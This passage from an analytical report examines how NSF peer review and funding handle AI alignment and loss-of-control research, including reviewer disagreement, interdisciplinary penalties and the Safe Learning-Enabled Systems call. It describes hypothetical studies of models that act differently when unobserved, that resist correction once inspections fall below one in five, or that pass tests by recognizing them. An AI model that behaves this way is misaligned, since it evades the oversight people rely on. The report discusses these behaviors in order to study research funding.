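NSF does not formally fund by average score, so a program officer could choose B. In the 1970s, however, its decisions usually followed the averages. Harnad cites figures from 1975 in which average ratings accounted for 92 percent of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics and 70 percent in solid-state physics, although staff apparently did not calculate the averages. Another statistical method gave lower figures. Choosing B would have been an exception, though an easier one to make in physics than in chemistry.

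Disagreement among reviewers can also help a proposal. For example, everybody might give A a 4, while two-thirds of all possible reviewers would give B a 5 and the rest a 1. With three reviewers chosen at random, B gets a perfect score 30 percent of the time. If the program can fund only proposals that average above 4, B has a 30 percent chance of funding and A has none. If an average of 4 is enough, A is always funded and B's chance is still 30 percent. With two reviewers, B's chance of a perfect score rises to 44 percent, so the lower minimum number of reviewers could help divisive proposals while making all outcomes more random.

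Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging reviewers' scores works against novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. They asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals with different spreads of scores, and found that the researchers, unlike the funding agencies, did not simply go by the average. But Boudreau and colleagues looked for a wider spread of scores on the most novel proposals in their competition and found none, although reviewers did mark those proposals down. Averaging may therefore matter less for novel proposals in general than for proposals whose premise divides reviewers.

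Panel discussion could give a sceptic's low score more weight. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested part of this in two medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal, saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise the original score. On scales of 8 or 9 points, reviewers who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by an average of 0.76 points, compared with reviewers who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. In the second competition, reviewers also explained their revisions, and those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal's weaknesses.

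The contrast is less clear than those two numbers suggest. Reviewers whose first score was near the top of the scale could be shown only lower or similar scores, and those who started near the bottom only higher or similar ones, so the two figures partly compare reviewers who liked a proposal with reviewers who didn't. Among reviewers who started in the middle and could have seen either, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was wider, at 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when Lane and colleagues compared the same person's reactions to different proposals, but that comparison uses fewer reviews. Criticism probably carries more weight than praise, but how much more is uncertain.

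Even modest revisions can change which proposals win. In the 160 cases where the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real opinions, 40 reviewers lowered their scores and 14 raised them. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of ten winners in one competition and two of five in the other. However, the reviewers saw only numbers. On a real panel, the two reviewers who gave proposal B a 5 could explain why and might persuade the third. Triage removes both effects because reviewers who never meet can't influence each other's scores in either direction. B would then need a sympathetic program officer or a rule that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal.

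### Which of these would affect alignment research

These studies suggest three mechanisms. Reviewers may dislike uncertainty and give lower marks to a project that could fail, even when they fully understand it. They may prefer familiar methods and misjudge an approach because they have never seen it work. Or they may disagree without being biased against risk or novelty. A good pilot study helps with the first problem. It helps less with unfamiliar methods, because a reviewer may distrust the pilot too, and it may not help with disagreement about whether the question matters.

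Reviewers' dislike of uncertainty should lower the invented AI proposal's scores only slightly, because its experiment will almost certainly produce a result. It would hurt a project on supervising AI systems far more capable than today's, because nobody can run a convincing pilot for it. But these studies concern uncertainty about whether research will succeed. None of them varied whether the danger motivating the research was real, which is the main point of disagreement about loss of control.

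A preference for familiar methods would also put the more theoretical alignment proposals at a considerable disadvantage, while having little effect on those that use standard methods. A reviewer from software testing would immediately recognize the methods in the invented proposal, but would find a mathematical model of an agent that resists correction much stranger. Proposals that combine several fields may face a separate penalty.

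Disagreement among reviewers is probably the largest problem for the loss-of-control version. They could differ a hundredfold on how likely the disaster is, so the scores could easily look like proposal B's. This disagreement is also more persistent than the luck that Cole, Cole and Simon measured, because a reviewer who thinks loss of control is fantasy will probably mark down every proposal about it. Adding reviewers would then show more accurately what the field believes, but it would also make rejection more likely if most of the field is doubtful.

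An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning each reviewer the loss-of-control version or the evaluation version and comparing the scores. If individual scores vary by about one grade, about 63 reviewers per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-grade difference. The total, about 126 reviewers, is fewer than Boudreau and colleagues recruited at a single medical school.

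### From medicine to NSF computer science

The finding on luck carries over best because it comes from NSF and depends mostly on arithmetic. Wherever a few people rate each proposal and often disagree, chance will decide many close cases. The exact figure of a quarter is less reliable because the proposals are half a century old, none came from computer science, and the new reviewers worked separately, whereas many NSF proposals now go to a panel. NSF had already used panels to supplement the written reviews in economics, but the study didn't reproduce that step.

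The medical experiments are a less certain guide to NSF review. Boudreau's and Lane's teams both hid applicants' names, while NSF asks reviewers to judge the researchers' qualifications. Reviewers might give a well-known computer scientist more benefit of the doubt for an odd idea than they would give an unknown one. Lane's team also warns that norms for evaluating colleagues' work vary between fields.

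Reviewers' opinions also influence funding more directly at NIH than at NSF. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, each NIH institute funds proposals largely in order of their scores until the money runs out, although its director can make exceptions. NSF's program officers have more room to balance a portfolio, so the same prejudice among reviewers could have less effect on funding there, unless the program officer shares it.

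The best recent evidence on NSF is consistent with that difference but doesn't test it. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,600 NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large research universities, including unfunded ones. It estimated from word patterns how much a chatbot had helped to write each abstract, and measured how closely the abstract resembled work the same agency had funded the year before. Proposals written with more chatbot help tended to be more conventional. At NIH they were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, while at NSF there was no clear difference.

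The data can't rule out that NSF favors conventional work. Among NSF awards, heavier chatbot use was associated with proposals only about 5 points less distinctive on a 100-point scale. Even if the most conventional NSF proposals succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the most distinctive ones, a 5-point shift would raise the success rate by only one percentage point, far too little to detect in 1,600 proposals. Qian and colleagues also stress that their findings are correlations, since researchers may use chatbots more for their safer projects. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian said the team could only speculate about why NIH favored these proposals, and suggested that reviewers there may reward incremental projects that yield several papers.

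How the team got its data may be more useful here than the result. Universities keep copies of their researchers' proposals, including those NSF declined, and two shared theirs under a confidentiality agreement. Someone could search such archives for proposals on scheming or loss of control and compare their success rate with that of other AI proposals. Two universities would probably hold only a handful of these, so the study would need data from many more. People would also need to read the proposals, because Qian and colleagues' measure of distinctiveness might miss a good deal of reframing. It barely changed when they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, which suggests that it tracks the subject of the research more than the wording.

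## Proposals that cross disciplines

The hypothetical study of how models behave when their inputs suggest nobody is watching stays within computer science, so one panel could judge all of it. Other alignment questions involve several disciplines. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to have a goal, game theorists study when an agent gains by deceiving an overseer, and only experiments can show whether a current model behaves that way. A project that needs philosophy, game theory and experiments doesn't clearly fit any one NSF program.

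### One project and three specialists

Suppose another team wants to know why a model accepts correction. The model might have something like a settled preference for it, or might accept it only because resisting brings no advantage while people are checking.

The team's game theorist writes a simple model in which an overseer inspects the agent's work with probability *p*. An agent that resists correction gains 1 if nobody inspects and loses 4 if somebody does. On average, it gains by resisting when 1 − *p* > 4*p*, or when *p* is below 0.2. An agent that calculates this way should start resisting once it learns that inspections have fallen below one in five, while an agent with a settled preference shouldn't change its behavior. The machine learning researcher trains small models at different inspection rates and looks for a switch to resistance. The philosopher works out what a switch would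 prove, since a model might also switch because it is imitating stories about careless guards.

A machine learning reviewer would ask for larger models and more comparisons with existing methods, and might treat the philosophy as a long introduction. A game theorist would see a textbook problem solved in one line, with no theorem, and would want the agent to learn the inspection rate over many rounds. A philosopher of mind would object that the team has assumed the disputed view that having a goal just means behaving as if one had it, and more experiments wouldn't answer that objection.

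All three complaints could be fair. NSF usually allows 15 pages for the project description, so each field gets about five, but each specialist is used to reading 15. The requests also conflict, because larger models would use up money meant for the philosopher's salary. *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey of software engineering researchers about publishing work that crosses fields, recorded similar complaints. Fourteen participants described reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise, and one described reviewers from different fields asking for conflicting revisions. Some also found it hard to satisfy a mixed grant panel. People whose work was rejected are not neutral about the reviews, but the complaint about conflicting requests is at least easy to believe.

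The specialists might also miss the most original part of the project, the claim that a switch at 20 percent can separate calculation from preference, because judging it takes some knowledge of all three fields. Bammer argues more generally, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, that researchers trained in one discipline may be ill-equipped to evaluate how a project plans to combine several.

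### Joint review and shared funding

The team has to submit to one funding call, but it can sometimes name other programs that should also review the proposal. NSF's *Learn About Interdisciplinary Research* advises applicants whose proposal doesn't clearly fit a program to email a program officer a one- or two-paragraph summary before submitting. The program officer then chooses how to review the proposal. The National Science Board's *Report to Congress on Interdisciplinary Research at the National Science Foundation* (2008) describes the options.

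A program officer can assemble a mixed panel, in which members from each relevant discipline discuss the proposals together. The game theorist could then explain why the simple model is enough for this purpose. But the panel might have only one game theorist and one philosopher among many computer scientists. According to *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011), even mixed panels generally judge interdisciplinary work by the standards of whichever discipline seems most relevant. Here that would probably be machine learning, and the project would look like a small experiment accompanied by a lot of text.

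Program officers can also arrange a joint review, which NSF calls co-review. Two or more programs send the proposal to their own panels, and each panel judges it from its own area of expertise. The program officers then decide together whether to fund it and how much each program will pay. Each panel can discuss the proposal fully, but compares it with proposals that devote all their pages to that panel's subject. The review may take longer if the programs work to different schedules.

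Joint review is most likely to fail when neither program will pay for the whole project. NSF funded 26 percent of proposals in fiscal 2021, according to its *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023). Suppose two programs each have a 26 percent chance of backing the team and decide independently. The chance of funding is about 7 percent if both must agree and about 45 percent if either can pay alone. Real decisions are not independent, because program officers talk and a strong proposal tends to impress both panels. If the two programs always agreed, the chance would be 26 percent under either rule. Joint review can therefore hurt the team when both programs must agree and help it when either can pay alone.

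Sharing the cost also gives each program officer a reason to fund a proposal, because the program gets a whole project for part of the price. But NSF sets no money aside for interdisciplinary proposals in programs that don't ask for them, so an economics program that pays half of the team's budget has to turn down some economics proposals. If that program withdraws, the computing program could pay the full cost or ask the team to do less, most obviously by dropping the game theory.

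Program officers often add written reviews from outside specialists, since they can't put an expert on every subject on one panel. A philosopher of mind could review the project without joining a panel of computer scientists. But the philosopher wouldn't be there to correct the panel if it misunderstood a written objection or gave it too much weight.

NSF has sometimes run separate competitions for such work. In a 2019 call for research across its directorates (its main divisions), NSF offered up to $3.6 million over five years. Applicants had to show that existing programs could not support their research, and NSF returned proposals on subjects those programs already covered. The hypothetical team would have struggled to show this, because a program as broad as Robust Intelligence could in principle fund its work. A proposal can therefore be ineligible for the special competition even if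 the regular program's panel would reject it as too unusual.

### The Australian proposals

The best measurement of how interdisciplinary proposals fare comes from Australia. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analyzed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The program covers every discipline, and the council supplied data on rejected proposals as well as funded ones. NSF does not publish data on rejected proposals.

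Applicants to the program choose from 1,238 research fields and give each chosen field a percentage of the project. Bromham and colleagues arranged the fields in a tree, with related fields on nearby branches, and scored each project with a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. Scores range from 0 for a project in one field to 1 for a project split evenly between fields as far apart as the tree allows. A collaboration between biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one between biochemists and geneticists.

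The chance of funding fell steadily as the score rose. The table applies the fitted curve to the invented project, treating its three fields as completely unrelated.

| Machine learning / game theory / philosophy | Score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 20.5% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.51 | 17.4% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.93 | 15.1% |
| Equal thirds | 1 | 14.7% |

The drop from top to bottom is about six percentage points, or more than a quarter of the original chance. That is a real handicap, but which reviewers a team happens to get probably matters more.

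Bromham and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The drop remained when they accounted for the year, the main research field, the number of fields listed and the type of university. Proposals with more lead researchers did slightly better, so large teams don't explain the drop. If it came only from pairing successful fields with less successful ones, the less successful fields should have gained from crossing disciplines, but nearly all fields lost.

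However, the score depends on what applicants declare. A team that expects a penalty can call its project 80 percent machine learning and mention the philosophy only briefly. If experienced applicants do this more often, part of the measured drop reflects which applicants declare that their work crosses fields. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that a team could gain three points by changing only the percentages it declares.

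### What NSF's figures add

NSF can't easily repeat the Australian analysis because it doesn't ask applicants whether their proposals are interdisciplinary. In 2008 the National Science Board told Congress that there was no solid information on how unsolicited interdisciplinary proposals fared.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of proposals reviewed by one panel with those reviewed by more than one. In its merit review report for fiscal 2016, NSF (2017) wrote that the latter had consistently done better in the past, by 4 to 6 percentage points, but did 2 points worse in 2016. NSF still tells applicants, based on what it calls preliminary analyses, that jointly reviewed proposals in most cases have a "slightly higher chance" of being recommended for funding.

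These figures don't contradict the Australian result. Program officers decide which proposals to send to a second panel, and they have little reason to send one they expect to decline. Also, only 1.6 percent of the proposals that went to panels in 2016 went to more than one, down from 2.7 percent in 2006, and NSF acknowledges that most multidisciplinary proposals are not among them. The invented team would more likely face a single panel, and no published figure shows how cross-disciplinary proposals do there.

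Shared funding is more common than joint review by panels. In 2016, 1,051 of NSF's research awards, about 12 percent, drew money from more than one division. Of those, 383 stayed within one directorate, as a project funded by two computing divisions would. The hypothetical team would probably need money from two directorates, because NSF funds computing and the social sciences through separate ones.

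From 2012 NSF ran INSPIRE, a program for bold interdisciplinary projects. In its 2013 call NSF invited proposals that some might consider "at a disadvantage in a standard NSF review process". According to *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*, most of the winners expected their projects to fail in ordinary merit review, so they had not sought funding that way. They may have been wrong about their chances, but any count of ordinary refusals would miss their proposals. NSF has since closed INSPIRE and introduced RAISE, another grant type for bold interdisciplinary proposals.

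### Weaker proposals or unsuitable reviewers

Bromham and colleagues do not establish why the Australian success rate fell as proposals became more interdisciplinary. Such proposals might be weaker on average, or reviewers might be judging work they don't understand, and either would produce the same decline.

Some of these proposals probably are weaker. A game theorist and a philosopher may need months to agree on what they mean by "preference", and the funding deadline may come first. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) describes how disagreements over method can slow such collaborations well before they submit anything for review. Such a team may apply with less preliminary data and a looser plan, and a reviewer in any field could fairly mark the proposal down for that.

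In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, the closest experts gave the lowest scores. This counts against the other explanation, that reviewers are harsh because they lack expertise. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites a similar result from Gallo and colleagues, who studied 1,044 reviewers. Its own experiment, in astronomy and with about a sixth as many reviewers, found at most a slight difference in scores by expertise.

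The two findings are consistent if each specialist is an expert on only part of the proposal. The game theorist is harsh about the game theory and the philosopher about the philosophy, and nobody is qualified to credit the combination. The invented project would then receive three kinds of expert criticism, while an ordinary proposal receives one. This is a guess, but it would explain how individually well-qualified reviewers could undervalue the project as a group.

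If reviewers hold cross-disciplinary work to a higher standard, the projects they fund should turn out better than average. In Britain, researchers with grants from at least two of the country's seven research councils published about as many papers per project as similar researchers funded by one council, but their papers received fewer citations over the next five years. This is only weak evidence against a higher standard, because readers often take longer to discover cross-disciplinary work.

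The same kind of researcher did well over a longer period. Among 709 pairs of British researchers with similar records up to 2010, those with money from more than one council won more grants, and more money in total, between 2011 and 2018. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Australian result, because the British records contain only successful applications, and these researchers may have applied more often and failed more often. A physicist who won one grant for physics and another for medical imaging also counts as crossing councils, even if neither proposal was interdisciplinary. The invented team could likewise send the experiment to a computing program and the game theory to an economics program, but it would then have to find separate money for the philosophy and could end up with funding for only one part.

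A fairer test would send the same proposals to specialists and to people who have worked across the relevant fields. Higher scores from the second group would suggest that reviewers' expertise is the problem, unless that group favors work like its own. In its budget request for 2020, NSF promised a similar group, a "cadre of experienced convergence researchers" to help review projects that merge disciplines.

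### Finding people who can judge the work

Reviewers who know several fields are scarce. NSF has also had trouble recruiting reviewers for small, fast-changing fields, and alignment is one of these. Cobb reports that NSF's chief management officer told the National Science Board in February 2026 that the agency's first step to address the shortage would be to revise its conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers.

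Those rules matter most in a small field. Suppose only 12 people in the country could judge all three parts of the invented project. If four of them have applied to the same program, half of the rest have recently worked with someone on the team, and a third of the remainder accept the invitation, NSF gets about one reviewer. Looser rules might bring in two or three more, but they would also let people review their friends' and rivals' proposals, which is a serious problem in a field this small. The National Science Board's plan to bring in more reviewers from industry would also widen the pool, since many alignment researchers work there. Some of them would have a different kind of conflict, though, because their employers sell the models under study.

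In September 2026 NSF's leadership went further and questioned whether merit review suits this work. Stone called the process the "gold standard" but wrote that other models may be better at identifying some kinds of research, "such as projects that span disciplinary boundaries". The two sources cited for this, Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of risk and a 2012 Board study of unusually large unsolicited proposals, don't directly concern disciplines.

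Stone also saw room for more prizes, challenges and payments tied to milestones, including where "interdisciplinary teams must be formed". For these, NSF must be able to specify the result it wants in advance. NSF could offer a prize for predicting the inspection rate at which a model starts to resist correction, and a mixed team might win it without satisfying three kinds of specialist. A prize for determining whether the model has a goal at all would be much harder to define.

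Ordinary grants may remain awkward for such a team. Stone described future discovery programs as advancing understanding "within a given directorate's disciplines", and Cobb reports that NSF plans fewer but broader calls. Broader calls could help a project that combines machine learning with software security, since both belong to computing. A team that also needs philosophers would still have to persuade a second directorate, or describe its project as computer science and leave the philosophy out.

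## The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call and the campaign behind it

Researchers whose subject fits no NSF program can try to get NSF to issue a call on it. People worried about AI risk tried this in January 2022. NSF passed over their topic, but a year later it issued a separate $20 million call for AI safety research, which Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, partly funded. The wording of that call and the projects NSF chose show what the agency accepted as AI safety research once it had decided to fund some.

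### The 2022 campaign

The campaigners targeted the Convergence Accelerator, an NSF program that funds multidisciplinary teams to turn research into practical solutions to social problems. The program takes on a few new topics each year. NSF accepted public suggestions for the 2023 topics until February 28, 2022. It planned to discuss ideas with up to 12 of the people who replied and fund workshops on some of those ideas before choosing the topics.

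Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a disinformation researcher funded by the program, told an AI safety email list about the invitation. A forum post, *Action*, quoted the email and recruited people to send coordinated replies. Dori-Hacohen believed that suggestions from a large group of researchers a couple of years earlier had led NSF to pick disinformation as a topic for 2021 and spend $9 million on it. Dori-Hacohen added that even a failed attempt might help if it inclined NSF's program managers to see AI safety as important.

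NSF's form already gave people a reason to reframe their concerns. In it, NSF asked for a societal need, the organizations with a stake in it, and examples of deliverables achievable in three years. Someone worried about AI systems that might not exist for a decade would have to offer something useful well before then.

The subject reached the workshop stage in October 2022 with a meeting at the University of California, Berkeley, on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, for which NSF paid $93,856. NSF based such workshops on suggestions it received, so someone presumably suggested this one, though not necessarily as part of the forum campaign.

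The organizers and NSF described the meeting differently. *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, the event page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group that ran the meeting, gives the aim as making AI "safe and controllable". One talk covered how to keep AI systems safe even as they become far more capable, and one discussion question was how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI systems could not run. NSF's public abstract for the award describes making AI "safe for public good" and lists topics such as algorithmic media, human-robot interaction and fair access. It also mentions regulating "powerful AI systems", but a search of NSF's abstracts for loss of control would miss this award.

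According to the center, NSF would use the workshop's report, and one from a related workshop on the ethical design of AI, to decide whether to fund a program of up to $40 million over three years. NSF chose water, chemical sensing and designs inspired by biology instead. This is weak evidence that NSF resisted the subject of AI risk. If 12 topics competed for three places, NSF had to reject nine, and it also rejected ethical design, a more familiar subject.

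### A separate call with two motives

NSF posted the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call on February 27, 2023. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. The call came from NSF's computing directorate, while the Convergence Accelerator belongs to its technology directorate. NSF planned to spend $10 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward this and listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

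It is unclear how much the 2022 campaign influenced the call, and NSF also had its own reasons to be interested. In September 2022 it held a workshop on safety and trust in AI-enabled systems that concentrated on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification (CPS-VO, *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, 2022). *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a later workshop, identifies the safe operation of autonomous control systems and robots as the program's catalyst. When the program was new, Federal News Network described it as an attempt to apply safety principles from bridges and airplanes to software.

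So the partners were funding the same research for different reasons. Open Philanthropy could justify the program as a way to reduce risks from advanced AI, and NSF could justify it as engineering. NSF's description of the program never mentions catastrophe, alignment or loss of control, though the government had already used similar language. A commenter on the 2022 forum post pointed out that a federal AI research plan from 2019 discussed misspecified goals and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

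Open Philanthropy had little control over who won grants. NSF ran the review and made the decisions, though Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, could observe the process and read anonymized reviews.

### What applicants had to prove

Every proposal needed four labeled sections, and NSF would return it without review if any was missing. NSF also added the contents of these sections to its usual two review criteria. The table shows how two invented projects might have met the requirements. One is on a delivery robot, and the other is the study of whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is watching.

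| Section | What NSF asked for | Delivery robot | Unwatched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | The learned parts of the system, and why they suit it | Software that spots pedestrians | A language model that does office tasks |
| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means here, and why it matters | The robot stays half a meter from people | Forbidden shortcuts are at most one point more common when nobody is watching |
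| Safety Plan | Assumptions about the environment, and a technique to establish how far the system is safe | Dry sidewalks; a program that calculates distances | Tasks like those in the test; a comparison of shortcut rates |
| Validation | Rigorous tests, including on an actual system, which can be a small-scale one | Simulated streets, then real ones | New tasks and new models |

The invented study fits the call reasonably well. NSF welcomed methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, and it counted general-purpose models as learning-enabled systems. Its examples of undesirable behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin. The study's budget would have been under the $800,000 limit for the smaller of the two grant types.

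The Safety Plan is the difficult part of a proposal on scheming. Any guarantee holds only under the stated assumptions about the environment, and the team has to assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. A scheming model might behave well because it recognizes the test. The team could study how often that happens, but it couldn't honestly promise that a model that passed would be safe after deployment. A broader property such as "people can always correct the system" is even harder to guarantee, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

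These requirements are easier to meet in robotics. An engineer can write down a minimum distance from pedestrians and check whether the robot keeps to it. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that safety is "less well-defined" for uses such as chatbots, and gives this as a reason for holding the later workshop. Robotics researchers already had the precise definition of safety that NSF asked everyone for, so the program could end up full of robots even if NSF had nothing against alignment.

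Purely theoretical work on future systems would also have struggled with the Validation section, because NSF wanted tests on an actual system. The allowance for small-scale systems helped researchers who could use a current model as a stand-in for a future one, but it was less help to those proposing a mathematical account of an agent that resists correction. Still, one of the winning projects, at Harvard, was largely theoretical.

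NSF also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries. That ruled out most work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A monitor for a model that might turn against its operators would probably have qualified, since it protects people from the system. Still, a cautious applicant might have worried about the wording. NSF limited the call to US universities and certain nonprofits, so company researchers could not lead proposals.

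### Why higher accuracy was not enough

NSF ruled out proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Without this rule, almost any machine learning project could have qualified, because nearly every improvement prevents some failures.

NSF argued that safety requires more than accuracy. Researchers usually test a model on a fixed set of examples, which gives limited assurance about how it will behave in new conditions. Suppose a driving program handles a million scenes, of which 10,000 are unusual, such as a train crossing the road in fog. It makes mistakes in 1 percent of the ordinary scenes and 20 percent of the unusual ones, for a total of 11,900. Researchers then cut the error rate in ordinary scenes to 0.4 percent without improving the unusual ones. The total falls by about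 half, to 5,960, but the car is no safer in the unusual scenes.

The argument is stronger for alignment. A model that pursues the wrong goal doesn't become safer by getting better at its work, and may become more dangerous, so higher scores on standard tests wouldn't show that it is safer.

Some AI safety researchers had another reason to like the rule. They worry that work presented as safety research can speed up development of more powerful AI. One forum commenter welcomed the exclusion as a ban on such work, but another replied that NSF's wording was narrower. A tool for understanding how models work could be eligible even if it mostly helped companies build stronger ones, as long as it didn't make models safer merely by raising their scores.

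### What NSF funded

NSF's announcement of the first awards listed 11 projects, which shared $10.9 million, and summarized each in a few lines. Those summaries are the first sample. The second is the titles of short talks that 21 grant recipients gave at the program's February 2025 meeting. The University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, which hosted the meeting, lists the titles on its page *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. The samples overlap because several of the first winners also spoke. The table counts the summaries (including project titles) and talk titles that contain at least one word from each group. A hyphen at the end of a word means that any ending counts.

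| Search words | 11 project summaries | 21 talk titles |
|---|---|---|
| catastroph-, existential, extinction | 0 | 0 |
| loss of control, scheming, decepti-, misalign- | 0 | 0 |
| align- | 1 | 1 |
| robust- | 0 | 1 |
| monitor- | 2 | 0 |
| safety-critical, mission-critical | 2 | 0 |
| unexpected, unknown, unpredictable, uncertain-, rare | 7 | 2 |
| vehicle, cars, robot-, autonom-, power systems | 6 | 4 |

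No title or summary mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. Nine of the 11 summaries match at least one of the last five groups, mostly because they are either about unfamiliar conditions or about machines such as cars and robots.

Word counts are a crude measure, though. None of the summaries contains the word "robust", yet most of these projects are about robustness. The one summary that contains "align" describes a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois that would check the output of generative models, and the summary mentions preventing bias and discrimination as well as aligning AI with human values. The search misses Harvard's *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, which aimed to provide theoretical assurances that AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior". That is close to a definition of alignment, so a reader might count two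 alignment projects instead of one.

NSF's full award abstracts for several of the program's projects have a similar emphasis to these summaries. The abstract reproduced in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* includes collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians among the hazards. NSF says another project, supported by the partnership with Open Philanthropy, will test its methods on small autonomous vehicles.

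A third abstract describes the systems it promises in a phrase that comes almost word for word from the call: "robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior". Applicants naturally use a funder's language, so the counts may reflect how NSF described the subject more than what the researchers cared about. An applicant privately worried about scheming had good reason to write about anomalous behavior instead.

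The absence of catastrophic risk among the 11 winners also does not show that reviewers penalized it. If one applicant in ten had mentioned catastrophe openly and reviewers had treated them like everyone else, there would still be about a 31 percent chance that none of them won. The real share may have been lower, since nothing in the call invited applicants to bring it up.

Later NSF awards are only slightly more explicit. One $500,000 CAREER award has "Human-(mis)alignment" in its title, but it funds work on autonomous control systems that work with people in areas like transportation, healthcare and manufacturing. A keyword search would count it as alignment research, as would a broad definition, but it isn't obviously about systems that escape human control. Another award funds shared tools for evaluating the safety of large language models, including a collection of attacks and defenses,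 which NSF expects to change as researchers' needs change.

Neither project clearly concerns loss of control. Later NSF awards may address it more directly, but nobody seems to have published a systematic search of them. Some other funders have since explicitly named misalignment in their calls.

### The fear of relabeled research

In a dispute about reframing in the comments on the 2022 forum post, critics expected ordinary engineers to present their work as AI safety. They weren't worried that alignment researchers would have to disguise their work as ordinary engineering.

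Supporters of the campaign expected NSF money to make the field more respectable and attract new people. Dori-Hacohen predicted that the funding would lead researchers to learn about AI safety and some to move into it, and that these effects would outlast the grants. Others thought NSF's approval would matter more than its money, because it would mark AI safety as a legitimate academic subject and make the research more credible to policymakers.

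One critic agreed about the prestige but doubted that NSF would fund the right work. Its reviewers might have impressive qualifications without understanding the problem. The best safety researchers would have little reason to go through a slow application, because private funders already offered quick decisions and couldn't find enough good projects. That would leave academics in neighboring fields who could "reframe their research as corresponding to 'safety'". The critic also thought that NSF would never spend enough to change the field's finances, and that private funders could cover even $170 million of good proposals, which was 2 percent of NSF's annual budget at the time. The call came to $10 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of the budget.

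A supporter replied that more good research would justify some wasted money, and that the surplus of private money might not last. Another suggested asking NSF to fund only a narrow subject, such as mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior), because vague topics would be easier to exploit. NSF instead wrote a broad call with strict rules about evidence. The rules excluded projects that only improved accuracy, but they did not exclude roboticists who already worked on collision avoidance.

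Whether the winners relabeled existing work depends on what counts as relevant to advanced AI, and informed readers disagreed about that too. In a later online discussion of alignment research, one participant wrote that Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison seemed to be the only NSF grant recipient doing anything relevant. Another, who had read the abstracts, judged most of the projects potentially relevant and argued that the line between near-term and advanced AI safety is disputed. The second participant based part of this argument on the mistaken belief that Open Philanthropy's staff helped evaluate the proposals, when they could only observe.

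Li's own project shows that the examples in a proposal can be a poor guide to how widely the research applies. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a driving model that encounters an object it was never trained on, labels it a billboard with 95 percent confidence, and predicts that it is safe to drive on. Someone looking for work on superhuman AI would probably pass over this example. But confident errors in unfamiliar conditions are a problem for any AI system, and they matter more as people rely on the system more.

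The prediction about prestige has some support. Naira Hovakimyan, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois who won one of the first awards, called it "very prestigious" in Tucker's report for the university. But Hovakimyan's project is on autonomous systems, so the award also fits the critics' prediction that established academics in related fields would win the money. To find out whether the program brought new people to alignment, someone would have to check what its grant recipients and their students worked on before and after.

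### Testimony about government money

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the harshest criticism in the thread. Habryka thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good, and reported talking over the years to several people in AI alignment and related organizations who had taken money from NSF or other government sources. "I think they regretted it in every instance," Habryka wrote, adding that they had found it very distorting for their research. Habryka also believed government funding had derailed other fields, such as nanotechnology.

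This is secondhand testimony from what Habryka called a "very very rough outline". He doesn't identify the grant recipients, say how many there were, or separate NSF from other agencies. He also doesn't explain whether the distortion began when they wrote their proposals or later, when having to keep to the funded plan could have changed which experiments they ran. People who already disliked government grants may have been more likely to discuss them with a known skeptic. Still, Habryka could hear complaints that researchers would not make publicly, and it would be surprising if all of them were unfounded.

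Dori-Hacohen's firsthand account is much more favorable. It describes NSF money as an opportunity that led to further grants. But the grants were for research on disinformation, which NSF had already made a priority, so the account offers little evidence of how a researcher with an unpopular subject would fare.

No academic seems to have published a firsthand account of rewording an NSF proposal on AI risk, or of having one rejected. Few may have tried, or those who have may prefer to keep quiet because they may need the same program officers and reviewers to support their next application, and because a grant winner who admitted hiding a project's motive would risk embarrassment.

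The 11 first-round projects are few enough that someone could compare the full proposals with NSF's summaries, then ask the researchers what they left out before applying.

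## EAGER, RAISE and Ideas Labs

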